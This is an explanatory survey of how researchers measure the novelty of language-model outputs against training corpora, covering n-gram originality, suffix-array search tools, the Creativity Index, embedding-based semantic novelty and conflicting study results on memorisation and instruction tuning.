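# Measuring how novel AI outputs are relative to their training data

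## What counts as new, and new compared with what

An AI output is novel to the degree that it differs from earlier material, especially the text, images or code the model was trained on. Researchers measure novelty by comparing outputs with a collection of earlier work and counting or grading the similarities. Their results matter for copyright disputes and for forecasts of how much research AI systems will do on their own, but they conflict, partly because "new" can refer to an output's wording, its meaning, its place in the history of a subject or the process that produced it.

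### How a language model learns from a corpus

A language model is a program that continues text. Its training corpus is all the text it learned from, which for a modern model contains trillions of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages, and developers add books, computer code, scientific papers and encyclopaedias. Dolma, the corpus behind the first of the OLMo models, holds three trillion tokens, 85% of them from Common Crawl. Collection stops on a date called the training cutoff, and the model learns nothing from text that appears later.

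During training, the model predicts each token in a passage by assigning a probability to every token that might come next. After "The study found that", in Barolo's example, it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of others. The training program then computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is about 2.5 if *p* was 8% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The program adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the loss slightly smaller. After trillions of such steps, the parameters encode statistical patterns in the corpus rather than a literal copy of it. The model can still reproduce some passages, which researchers call memorisation. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell whether a given sentence is a memorised passage, a paraphrase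 of one or something no one has written before.

To write, the model makes the same prediction, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Raising a setting called temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Because the same prompt can give different outputs, novelty studies score hundreds or thousands of them.

A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Most developers then train it further on sample requests with good answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers, to get an instruction-tuned model of the kind behind chatbots. This data is also part of the training corpus, so Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, searched it as well as the base model's training data when they checked how much of a model's writing was already in the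 corpus.

### The unit, the reference corpus and the baseline

Anyone who measures novelty has to decide how large a piece of the output to compare. The smallest unit in common use is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. An output's originality is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the collection searched, and this share depends on *n*. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives a toy example in which the corpus contains only "hello" and "world", each letter is a token, and the output is "lloyd". One of the output's five single letters is new (the y), as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples and both of its runs of four. Its originality is therefore 20% when *n* is 1 and 100% when *n* is 4.

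Measured novelty depends heavily on n-gram length. When Padmakumar and colleagues had an instruction-tuned OLMo model write lines of poetry, 40% of the 4-grams were absent from its training corpus, compared with about 70% of the 5-grams and 87% of the 6-grams. They used only these three lengths because almost all shorter n-grams appear in the corpus and almost all longer ones don't.

A paraphrase shares few long n-grams with its source, so it counts as new when novelty is measured by n-grams. Researchers who regard it as a copy compare whole passages using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text or image so that similar items lie close together. An output's semantic novelty is the distance from its embedding to the nearest one in the collection. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compare whole passages in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the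 Lens of Semantic Similarity* because they count paraphrase and reformatting as reuse. Research ideas are even harder to compare, since two proposals can share a method without sharing vocabulary, and people who know the field usually make the comparison. For images, the unit of comparison can be the whole image or a patch of it.

The reference corpus is the collection with which one compares the output. It may be the model's own training corpus, a stand-in such as a large sample of the web, or the published literature of a field. Padmakumar and colleagues scored the same human-written lines of poetry against two training corpora. They found that 19% of the 4-grams in those lines were absent from Dolma and 32% were absent from the Pile, the smaller corpus used to train the Pythia models.

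Searching a web corpus in place of a model's actual training data can make outputs look either less or more novel than they are. The corpus may include pages that the developers filtered out, so a match does not prove the model was trained on the phrase, and it may lack licensed books or private data that they added. The choice of corpus may even reverse a conclusion. In 2024, Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of internet text and reported that training on human preferences lowers the originality of a model's writing. Padmakumar and colleagues searched the actual training data and found that originality rose. They suggest the difference in corpus as a possible cause, though they could test only one pair of models.

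A finding that 70% of an output's 5-grams are original means little without a human score for comparison, because people also repeat stock phrases, quotations and legal formulas. Researchers therefore score comparable human work in the same way and use it as a human baseline. This work must come from outside the training corpus, because a story in the corpus would match itself and get an originality of zero. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and made sure that none was in the training data of the models they tested.

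Davydov and colleagues divide each output's similarity to the corpus by the median similarity of human texts of the same kind and length. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as human writing is, and a higher score means it is closer. They do this because their search tools favour short documents and material near the start of a document, which distorts raw scores. The method doesn't settle which human writers to use for comparison. Padmakumar and colleagues used the reference answers from their test sets to represent average human writing, whereas the *New Yorker* publishes professionals, and a model could do well against one group and badly against the other.

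### New to the maker and new to history

Philosophers and psychologists faced much the same problem with human ideas. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the image first, yet it would be odd to deny the girl any credit. Boden calls an idea P-creative ("psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and H-creative ("historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but a P-creative idea need not be H-creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of Newton, who worked out the calculus without knowing what Leibniz had done.

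An output is new to a model if it is absent from the training corpus, and new to history if it is absent from everything anyone has recorded. In ordinary use, an output can be new to the model but not to history. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a training cutoff of 30 September 2024. If it had proved a theorem that a journal printed in January 2025, the proof would have been absent from its corpus but already in the literature, and the model would have been in the same position as the girl in Boden's example. Web search changes this, because it can place the journal article in the model's prompt. Boden would similarly hesitate to credit the girl if an adult had just worked one or two of the key ideas into the conversation.

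In the opposite case, an output is new to the user, whom Boden's pair of terms leaves out, but not to the model or to history. A model may offer a chemist a technique from an obscure paper in its training corpus, and the chemist, who has never heard of it, may take it for a discovery. Padmakumar and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely only on ordinary readers' preferences, since a novice may rate a poem highly without knowing that the model copied it word for word.

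Boden was interested in how a person arrives at an idea. An output's absence from the training corpus is only indirect evidence of that, since it shows only that there was no copy to take. Its presence doesn't prove copying either, because a model that can add will produce sums that also appear in textbooks. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that what matters is what caused the idea, so Newton deserves credit for his calculus because he did not get it from Leibniz. Applying her test to a model would require knowing which parts of the training corpus caused an output.

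### Why novelty is not quality

Almost any random string is new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences (5-grams), and a corpus of three trillion tokens can contain at most three trillion of them, or about one in a hundred billion. A program that picked tokens uniformly at random would therefore score close to 100% on 5-gram novelty. Raising a model's temperature makes its sampling somewhat closer to uniform.

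An answer can be original and still be nonsense, so definitions of creativity usually require a second property. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats a psychology example from 1962, in which "7,363,474" is an original answer to "How much is 12 + 12?" Kant had already warned of "original nonsense". In 2012 the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave what they called the standard definition: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham, 2023) quotes this definition and notes that others say "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" for the second property, and that the idea goes back at least to Morris Stein in 1953.

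The word "both" matters when combining originality and usefulness into a single score. If the two are added, an aeroplane made of cinder blocks gets a respectable score for originality alone, and a reinvented wheel gets one for usefulness alone. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, use these examples to argue for multiplication. Their simplest score is √(*O* × *U*), where originality *O* and usefulness *U* each range from 0 to 1, so a zero on either makes the score zero. Padmakumar and colleagues use the harmonic mean of originality and quality, 2*OQ*/(*O* + *Q*), for the same reason. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, compared with 0.5 under a plain average. They call the combined score "novelty", which can be confusing because it is closer to what psychologists mean by creativity.

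Quality is harder to measure than novelty. For fiction, Saakyan and colleagues divide appropriateness into whether a phrase makes sense by itself and whether it fits its context; "he tended at cloud finger" fails both tests. The task is easier in school mathematics, where Davydov and colleagues discard wrong answers before measuring novelty. In the arts, judgements of quality change over time. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* contrasts van Gogh, who died poor and unknown, with Ernest Meissonier, a celebrated painter of the same period whose work is now mainly of historical interest.

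Some scholars would drop value from the definition of creativity, and the psychologist Robert Weisberg proposes intentional novelty instead. A drawback of his definition is that any odd sentence counts as creative if somebody wrote it on purpose. Requiring intention can also decide in advance whether machines are creative. Kim and Runco describe an optional version of their formula with a factor for intentionality, which they set to zero for anything purely AI-generated, so every such product scores zero whatever it contains. That score follows from how they define creativity and does not show whether the product resembles anything earlier.

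### The closed-corpus problem

An exact test of whether wording or meaning is new requires searching the training corpus, which outsiders cannot do for the leading commercial models. According to Barolo, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose little more than the training cutoff, the size of the corpus or its main sources. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how much developers disclose, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

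Many models that people call open do not allow a direct comparison between their outputs and their training data. Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama have downloadable weights, the learned parameters, but come without the training data. A few projects publish the scripts that collected their data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also excludes these projects, because links die and pages change, so a researcher who runs the scripts today gets a different corpus.

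That leaves a few model families whose training data anyone can obtain. The ones that recur in this research are OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Pythia (EleutherAI) and SmolLM (Hugging Face). Even with these, exact search takes a lot of computing time and storage. The OLMo 3 corpus contains about six trillion tokens, and in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build a searchable 52-terabyte index of it.

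The models are also small. Davydov and colleagues used versions of SmolLM with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, Padmakumar and colleagues used models of up to 12 billion, and Barmina and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The most precise evidence on novelty therefore comes from models much less capable than those most people use. It may not apply to stronger models, which might memorise more of their training data but might also be better at combining what they have learned. We can't tell from the small models which effect would be larger. Saakyan and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 only in an exploratory follow-up, because they could not compute exact n-gram scores for them. Studies of the strongest models mostly rely on web text as a stand-in for the training data, the published literature and expert judgement.

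Researchers have defined "new" in four main ways. By the first definition, an output is new to the extent that its wording does not occur in the corpus. By the second, it is new when its meaning is far from that of anything in the corpus. By the third, it is new when experts search for a precedent and find none. By the fourth, it is new when no particular training example was responsible for it.

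## The view that novelty is wording absent from the corpus

Defining novelty as wording absent from the reference corpus makes it a matter of fact. Two researchers who search the same corpus for the same ten-word run get the same answer, and neither has to judge whether the phrase is original. When a search finds a match, it also returns the document, so a sceptic can read the passage.

Exact matching is also a lenient test. Copying a sentence word for word copies its meaning too, but a paraphrase can copy the meaning and still count as novel. Merrill, Smith and Elazar therefore suggest, in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, that novelty of wording is an upper bound on novelty of meaning. This makes a low score hard to dismiss, since counting paraphrases as copies could only lower it.

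*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) counts matches between generated text and training data to test whether language models have learned to build sentences or only to repeat them. Quality scores can't show this, because a model that copies a coherent paragraph gets full marks for coherence. New text is better evidence that a model can combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways.

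### Originality at each length

A text of *T* tokens contains *T* − *n* + 1 n-grams. In the toy example, with "lloyd" as the output and "hello" and "world" as the corpus, originality rises from 1/5 for single letters to 2/2 for runs of four. The score can't fall as *n* grows, because any long run that occurs in the corpus contains shorter runs that also occur there. Merrill and colleagues and Padmakumar and colleagues both describe originality at one point as the share of n-grams that *do* occur in the corpus, but their results use the share that don't.

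Calculating originality requires choosing *n*. Merrill and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't, which one could call the match length. A token's match length is the length of the longest run that ends there and occurs in the corpus. In "lloyd" the match lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The second l ends the run "ll" and the o ends "llo", both of which are in "hello", while y is in neither corpus word. The mean is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. The maximum is useful for detecting a single long copied passage, which barely changes the mean of a long document.

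### Finding a phrase among trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus once for every n-gram would take far too long, so researchers sort its suffixes in advance into a suffix array. A suffix is the text from one position in a document to the document's end, so "hello" and "world" have ten suffixes between them. In alphabetical order, these are d, ello, hello, ld, llo, lo, o, orld, rld and world. The array stores only the position where each suffix starts, because storing the suffixes themselves would take much more space.

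Sorting puts every occurrence of a phrase side by side. In the toy corpus, the three occurrences of the letter l begin the suffixes ld, llo and lo, which are next to each other in the list. To find such a group, the computer looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, discards the other half and repeats. A list of 500 billion positions therefore needs about 39 steps. The search engine infini-gram applies this method to corpora of trillions of tokens and keeps the sorted lists on fast disks, because they are too big for a computer's memory.

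In *OLMOTRACE*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool on top of infini-gram that highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training corpus. A typical answer in their tests had 458 tokens and therefore more than 100,000 runs of consecutive tokens. They showed that one search per starting position is enough, so the tool doesn't have to search for every run.

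The toy corpus shows why. A search for "lloyd" finds no exact match, but it ends where "lloyd" would go in the list, between llo and lo. Because the list is alphabetical, one of those two neighbours must be the suffix that shares the longest beginning with "lloyd". It is llo, so the longest match starting at the first letter is three letters long. Searches for "loyd", "oyd", "yd" and "d" then give lo, o, nothing and d. The program drops lo and o because both lie inside llo, and reports "llo" and "d".

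The searches for different starting positions can run at the same time. OLMoTrace took 4.46 seconds on average to compare an answer against a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, on a machine without graphics processors. It then discards most of the matches, because short runs of common words occur on thousands of unrelated pages. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of each run's tokens and keeps the runs with the smallest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 runs, each with up to ten source documents.

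In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. In another, a model solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one line of its working, a standard calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten, in the data its developers had used for further training. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match does not prove the document caused the output.

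Merrill and colleagues built a different index, Rusty-DAWG, from a data structure that geneticists use to search genomes. It follows one link for each token of the query, so a search takes no longer in a large corpus than in a small one. However, it needs more storage than a suffix array, at 29 bytes per corpus token instead of 7. At that rate, an index of the Pile's 334 billion tokens takes nearly ten terabytes. The choice of index affects only speed and storage, since any exact search of the same corpus finds the same matches.

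### Models compared with people

McCoy and colleagues named their set of tests RAVEN, after the Poe poem whose narrator can't tell whether the bird is repeating a word or making one up. They trained three models on 103 million words of Wikipedia and also tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. Each model received 1,000 prompts from held-out documents and continued each one for about 1,000 words. The human baseline was the text that followed each prompt in the original document.

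For short n-grams, the models were less original than people. Among the models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of the 2-grams were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For 3-grams, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. Above *n* = 6, the models were more original than people. One model, Transformer-XL, wrote sentences whose overall grammatical structure appeared in no training sentence 74% of the time. GPT-2 also coined words, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness".

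Yet the same models sometimes copied long passages, and a few of the passages GPT-2 copied in full from its training corpus were more than 1,000 words long. McCoy and colleagues attribute the long copies to repetition in the corpus. The Wikipedia training set has 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and they share many sentences. All three models trained on Wikipedia reproduced a 100-word sequence that occurs 56 times in the training set.

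Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with the eight Pythia models and found the opposite pattern. Pythia produced a slightly higher share of new n-grams than people did for lengths of up to four tokens, and a lower share for longer ones. Of the 2-grams written by the largest Pythia model, 8% were new, compared with 5% in human text. For 10-grams, the figures were 93% and 98%.

| | McCoy and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues |
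|---|---|---|
| Models | Three trained on Wikipedia, and GPT-2 | Eight Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters |
| Training corpus | 103 million or 7.7 billion words | 334 billion tokens |
| Choice of next token | From the 40 likeliest | From the whole vocabulary |
| Human baseline | Held-out text from the same collection | Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff |
| New 2-grams, models and people | 2–3% and 6% (Wikipedia models) | 8% and 5% |
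| Long n-grams | Models more original above *n* = 6 | Models less original above *n* = 4 |

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and their data may explain the difference. The Pile is about thirty times the size of GPT-2's corpus. The sampling methods probably matter too. McCoy and colleagues sampled only from a model's 40 most likely tokens, and such restrictions lower originality. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia's sampling, its text became less original than human text even for short n-grams, as in RAVEN.

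For long n-grams I would look first at the human baseline.

McCoy and colleagues took their human-written comparison text from the same collection as the training corpus, so a passage that the collection repeats could appear in both and make human writing look unoriginal. Merrill and colleagues found this problem in the Pile. Of the 1,000-token documents in its held-out portion, 2.4% were in the training portion in full, and 25% shared a run of at least 50 tokens with it. Chance can't explain this much overlap. If each token carries about 1.6 bits of information, a run of 24 tokens could take about 500 billion forms, more than the number of tokens in the Pile, so almost every run of that length in a new document should be absent from the training portion.

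The study's main finding changed with the baseline. A workshop version, Merrill, Smith and Elazar's *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models*, compared Pythia with the held-out text and reported that the model tended to be more original than people. Compared with the later Reddit posts and papers, which can't have leaked into the Pile, the model was less original at every n-gram length above four.

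Much of what Pythia copied was boilerplate. One 64-token run was the opening of a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile, and another was a list of Linux libraries that occurs 213,000 times. A programmer would copy these too. Larger models copied more, with the mean match length rising from 4.2 tokens in the smallest model to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in human text. The longest match was 376 tokens for the largest model and 66 in human text.

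Sampling settings affected novelty more than model size did. At a temperature of 1, 93% of the largest model's 10-grams were new, compared with 71% at 0.5. The extreme case was beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. With eight continuations, one document the model wrote contained a 408-token passage from its training corpus. A measurement of a model's originality therefore depends on its settings as well as the model itself, and commercial chatbots usually use settings closer to the cautious end than to plain sampling.

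### Counting words instead of n-grams

N-gram originality gives a separate score for each n-gram length. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) combines the lengths into one score, the Creativity Index, which reflects how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets already on the web. The index starts from L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that are unique at length *L*. A word is unique at length *L* if no run of *L* or more words that includes it occurs in the reference corpus.

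Suppose a text has ten words, its first six occur in the corpus as a single run, and nothing else in it matches. At *L* = 5 and *L* = 6, the run is long enough to count, which leaves four of the ten words uncovered and gives an L-uniqueness of 0.4. At *L* = 7, no match is long enough, so the score is 1.0. The Creativity Index adds these scores over a range of lengths, which gives 1.8 out of a possible 3 for lengths 5 to 7.

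N-gram originality gives the same text a higher score. Two of the text's six 5-grams lie inside the matching run, so its originality at *n* = 5 is 4/6, or 0.67. The two measures differ because a word at the edge of a copied run also belongs to new n-grams that extend past the run. L-uniqueness counts that word as copied regardless of those n-grams.

To compute the index, a program has to find every matching run in a text. Checking each run separately is slow, because a 500-word text contains about 125,000 of them. Lu and colleagues instead use two pointers, one at the start of the current run and one at its end. The program moves the end pointer forward until the run no longer occurs in the corpus, then moves the start pointer forward by one word. Any part of a run that occurs in the corpus also occurs there, so the program doesn't recheck the shorter run and continues from where the end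 pointer stopped. Neither pointer moves back, so a 500-word text needs at most 1,000 checks.

The researchers gave several models, including ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat and an instruction-tuned OLMo, the first sentence of a novel extract, poem or speech and had them write several paragraphs. They searched RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. The human texts scored higher than the models' texts by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, an average of 66.2%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative did not significantly change its score.

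These human texts were by professional and often famous writers, so the gap doesn't show how models compare with people in general. The index also varies among published authors, with *The Hunger Games* scoring 35% above *Twilight*. Because famous texts are all over the web, Lu and colleagues had to remove every document that copied, quoted or cited the human text they were scoring. This may raise the human scores slightly, because a page that quotes a novel is also more likely than most to share other phrases with it.

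RedPajama was a poor substitute for GPT-4's training data, much of which was newer or private. The researchers instead had three other models write a comparison corpus, on the theory that models trained on similar data pick up similar habits. Measured against that corpus, human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. This shows that GPT-4 wrote more like other models than novelists did, but it is weaker evidence about how much GPT-4 took from its own training data.

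### Combining originality with quality

Unusual wording is easy to produce and often bad. In a study by Saakyan and colleagues, about 91% of the phrases in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative by expert writers. Padmakumar and colleagues account for this by taking the harmonic mean of originality and quality, so an output with originality 0.4 and quality 0.8 scores 0.53.

They tested models on three tasks, with 250 prompts for each: completing a children's story from its opening line, writing a line of poetry that followed an instruction, and solving practical problems that require using everyday objects in unusual ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. Its grades correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.53 to 0.62). The table gives quality first and originality at *n* = 5 second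 for three OLMo models.

| Task | OLMo, 1 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion | OLMo, 7 billion, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.61, 0.38 | 0.77, 0.37 | 0.85, 0.42 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.62, 0.71 |
| Practical problems | 0.28, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.52 | 0.62, 0.56 |

The larger base model got a higher combined score on every task. On stories and practical problems, the gain came from better quality at almost the same originality, while on poetry it came from originality. By contrast, larger Pythia models copied more. Neither Lu and colleagues nor McCoy and colleagues found a consistent trend with size in the models they tested, so size probably has little effect on wording alone over the ranges that most of these studies cover.

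Raising the temperature of the 7-billion-parameter base model from 0.5 to 2.0 made its wording steadily more original. The combined score rose at first, then fell once the loss of quality outweighed the gain in originality, and the best temperature differed from task to task. Prompting had a smaller effect. Asking the tuned model for rare, high-quality answers, or telling it not to reuse ideas from its earlier attempts, raised the combined score slightly for stories and poems and lowered it for practical problems.

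Like originality, the combined score depends on *n*. The tuned model's lines of poetry scored about 0.41 at *n* = 4 and 0.67 at *n* = 6, so scores can be meaningfully compared only at the same *n*.

The human baseline for poetry also looks doubtful. At *n* = 5, 71% of the tuned model's runs were new, compared with 36% of those in the human lines, which would make a small model about twice as original as the poets. When the human lines were scored against the Pile instead, their originality barely moved between *n* = 5 and *n* = 6, from 0.51 to 0.52, whereas ordinary writing becomes much more original with each extra token. The flat score would make sense if many of the lines were on web pages in the corpus and so matched at any length, though very short lines could have a similar effect.

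Padmakumar and colleagues later extended the work in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (ICLR 2026), adding a third family of models, OLMo 2, and a model with 32 billion parameters. In this version, only some base models scored below human text. Larger size and further training again raised the combined score, and the researchers attribute both gains to better quality. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter OLMo with an OLMo 2 of the same size raised originality itself.

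### The dispute over tuning

Lu and colleagues compared three base models with versions that their developers had trained further on human preferences. The tuned versions scored 30.1% lower on the Creativity Index. In Padmakumar and colleagues' first set of experiments, by contrast, the tuned OLMo model was more original than its base model on all three tasks. The increase was small for stories and practical problems and large for poetry, a format that closely matched the model's instruction data.

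Their suggested explanation, the difference in reference corpus, is plausible but incomplete. Lu and colleagues scored each base model and its tuned version against the same corpus, so the explanation works only if gaps in that corpus hid more of the base model's borrowing than of the tuned model's. RedPajama also lacked the instruction data, which should have made the tuned models look more original than they were.

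The tasks also differed. Lu and colleagues collected several paragraphs of continuous prose, while the largest effect in the other study came from single lines of poetry. The base models in that study also saw five sample answers before each task, which may have steered their wording. Nobody has scored the same outputs against both corpora, which would show how much the corpus matters. For now, the evidence that tuning makes models copy more wording comes from a stand-in corpus, and the evidence that it makes them copy less comes mainly from one pair of small models.

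Some of the apparent conflict may also come from confusing originality with diversity, which is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a model that wrote the same new sentence a thousand times would be original but not diverse. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn (2025) measured diversity at each stage of training in the OLMo and OLMo 2 models. Instruction tuning reduced it, and the largest drop came from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Readers who find chatbot prose repetitive may therefore be right even if its phrases are absent from the corpus.

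Lu and colleagues repeated their comparison, counting close paraphrases as matches. They used a distance based on embeddings of individual words, which is small when each word in one phrase has a near-synonym in the other. The loss from tuning shrank from 30.1% to 8.9%, and they speculate that tuning had mainly taught the models a style of wording that people like. But the gap between human novelists and models grew from 52% to 102%. At *L* = 11, the difference in L-uniqueness between human novels and the tuned OLMo model's prose was 3.7% with exact matching and 16.3% with paraphrases included, so some of the long runs that exact matching had counted as new were rewordings of text already on the web.

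## The view that novelty is distance in meaning

Some researchers compare meanings instead of words because of rewordings like these. Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The committee rejected the proposal because it would cost too much", and a model writes "Members turned the plan down on grounds of expense". The two sentences share only the word "the", so every run of two or more words in the output is new, but the output adds no information to the corpus.

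A model can learn a fact from several documents and state it in wording found in none of them, so exact matching will often miss where the content came from. Davydov and colleagues illustrate this with one model output and its two closest passages in the training corpus, which convey the same information as the output. The n-gram overlap shrank as *n* grew, while the embedding similarity stayed high.

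### Measuring the distance

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but an embedding of two numbers is just an arrow on a sheet of paper. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the products and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. The semantic novelty of an output *x* is then

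novelty(*x*) = min over *d* of [1 − cos(*x*, *d*)],

where *d* runs over all the documents in the reference corpus.

Suppose an output is at (3, 4) and a corpus has three documents, at (4, 3), (5, 0) and (−4, 3). All four vectors have length 5. The output's cosine with the first document is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96, and its cosines with the other two are 0.6 and 0. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives distances of 0.04, 0.4 and 1. The output's semantic novelty is its distance to the nearest document, 0.04. Without the first document, its novelty would be 0.4. Adding documents to a corpus can lower the score but never raise it.

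Because only the nearest document counts, an output that combines two sources can look new. If the corpus held documents at (5, 0) and (0, 5) and the output's embedding lay midway between them, its novelty would be about 0.29, even if every fact in it came from one document or the other. Davydov and colleagues accept this because they treat distance from every single passage as evidence that a model composed its output instead of reusing a passage. Scoring short pieces of the output separately would still detect a text that copies half of each source.

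*LLM Review* (2026) applies the formula to AI-written science fiction. It compares each sentence of a story with 250-word chunks of SFGram, a science-fiction collection, and also measures how far the story widens the spread of the collection's embeddings. Researchers score scientific papers in a similar way, and pictures using image embeddings. A novelty score of 0.3 in one study doesn't mean the same as 0.3 in another, because the studies use different embedding models and corpora.

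### Searching a training corpus by meaning

Davydov and colleagues wanted to search a model's whole training corpus, where the simple formula takes a lot of computation. Their method, published in 2025 as *Un-Attributability* and revised in 2026, uses a fast search to pick candidates, then a slower comparison to score them.

For the first stage, they cut the corpus into overlapping 512-token chunks and embedded each one with the GIST embedding model. They embedded each output the same way and retrieved the 100 chunks with the highest cosine similarity to it. Embedding the corpora of two model families took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Once the index existed, scoring all the answers to one question set took about an hour and a half.

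A single embedding for 512 tokens loses detail, so the second stage uses ColBERTv2, which compares texts token by token. It gives each token its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words (*ColBERTv2*, 2021). For each token of the output, it finds the most similar token in the candidate passage, then adds up these similarity scores. If the scores for a three-token output were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total would be 2.4.

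Longer outputs have more tokens to add up, so Davydov and colleagues divide the total by the number of tokens, which gives 0.8 here. They then divide by the mean score of human texts from outside the corpus. If that mean were 0.64, the output's calibrated similarity to the corpus would be 1.25, or 25% above the human mean. They repeat the calculation with the output and the candidates cut into pieces of 50 tokens, 100 tokens and so on up to 500, because short pieces are better for detecting a borrowed sentence and long ones for detecting a borrowed page.

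Reranking often changed which passage came first. In more than 700 cases, it moved GIST's second-ranked passage to the top. Most of the passages that came first after reranking were among GIST's first 20 candidates and few were among the last ten, which suggests that retrieving more than 100 would make little difference. This check can't detect close passages that GIST scored as distant, and missing them makes an output look more novel than it is.

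### Why the scores need a human baseline

Search programs of this kind score some passages higher for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested retrievers that give each passage one embedding. They built pairs of passages from Wikipedia text that differed in one way, with 250 questions for each comparison. A sentence containing the answer scored higher by itself than when followed by unrelated sentences from the same article. It also scored higher when it came at the start of a passage rather than further down, and when it spelled a name exactly as the question did.

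In the hardest test, one passage repeated the name in the question without answering it, and the other had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. ColBERTv2 scored the passage with the answer higher in only 7.6% of pairs. These tests matched questions with passages, whereas Davydov and colleagues match passages with passages, so the size of the effect may differ.

Calibration helps because the human texts go through the same search at the same lengths. A preference for short passages raises both scores, and dividing one by the other cancels most of the effect. Davydov and colleagues also measured the effect of position directly, using sentences from 9,518 educational web pages. The chunk containing the sentence usually ranked first, and it dropped by about one place on average when the sentence came at the chunk's end. But the task was to find an exact copy of the sentence among the chunks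 of its own page, which is much easier than finding a paraphrase among trillions of tokens.

Division can't remove a preference that affects human and model text differently, and the preference for exact words may be one. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes the ColBERT score as a soft form of keyword matching. If identical tokens scored 1 and all others 0, the total would count shared words. The real score also rises with similarity in meaning, but repeating the corpus's words still raises it. Two answers with the same content can therefore differ in measured novelty because one uses more conventional wording.

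### Results for two families of small models

Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and its successor SmolLM2 at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Like Merrill and colleagues, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers from Dolma as the human baseline for open-ended writing, and kept 1,210 documents. The models either continued a document from its first 1,000 tokens or wrote without any context.

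They also used three benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) has 817 questions in 38 categories, and in OpenRewriteEval the model rewrites a text. They scored only correct answers on the first two and only rewrites that overlapped enough with a reference text on the third.

| Task | Human baseline | Calibrated similarity (1 = human level) |
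|---|---|---|
| Continuing a document | The document's real continuation | About 1, slightly higher for SmolLM2 |
| Writing without context | Random passages from the same documents | Above 1, mostly falling as length increases |
| Mathematics problems | The benchmark's answers | About 1 |
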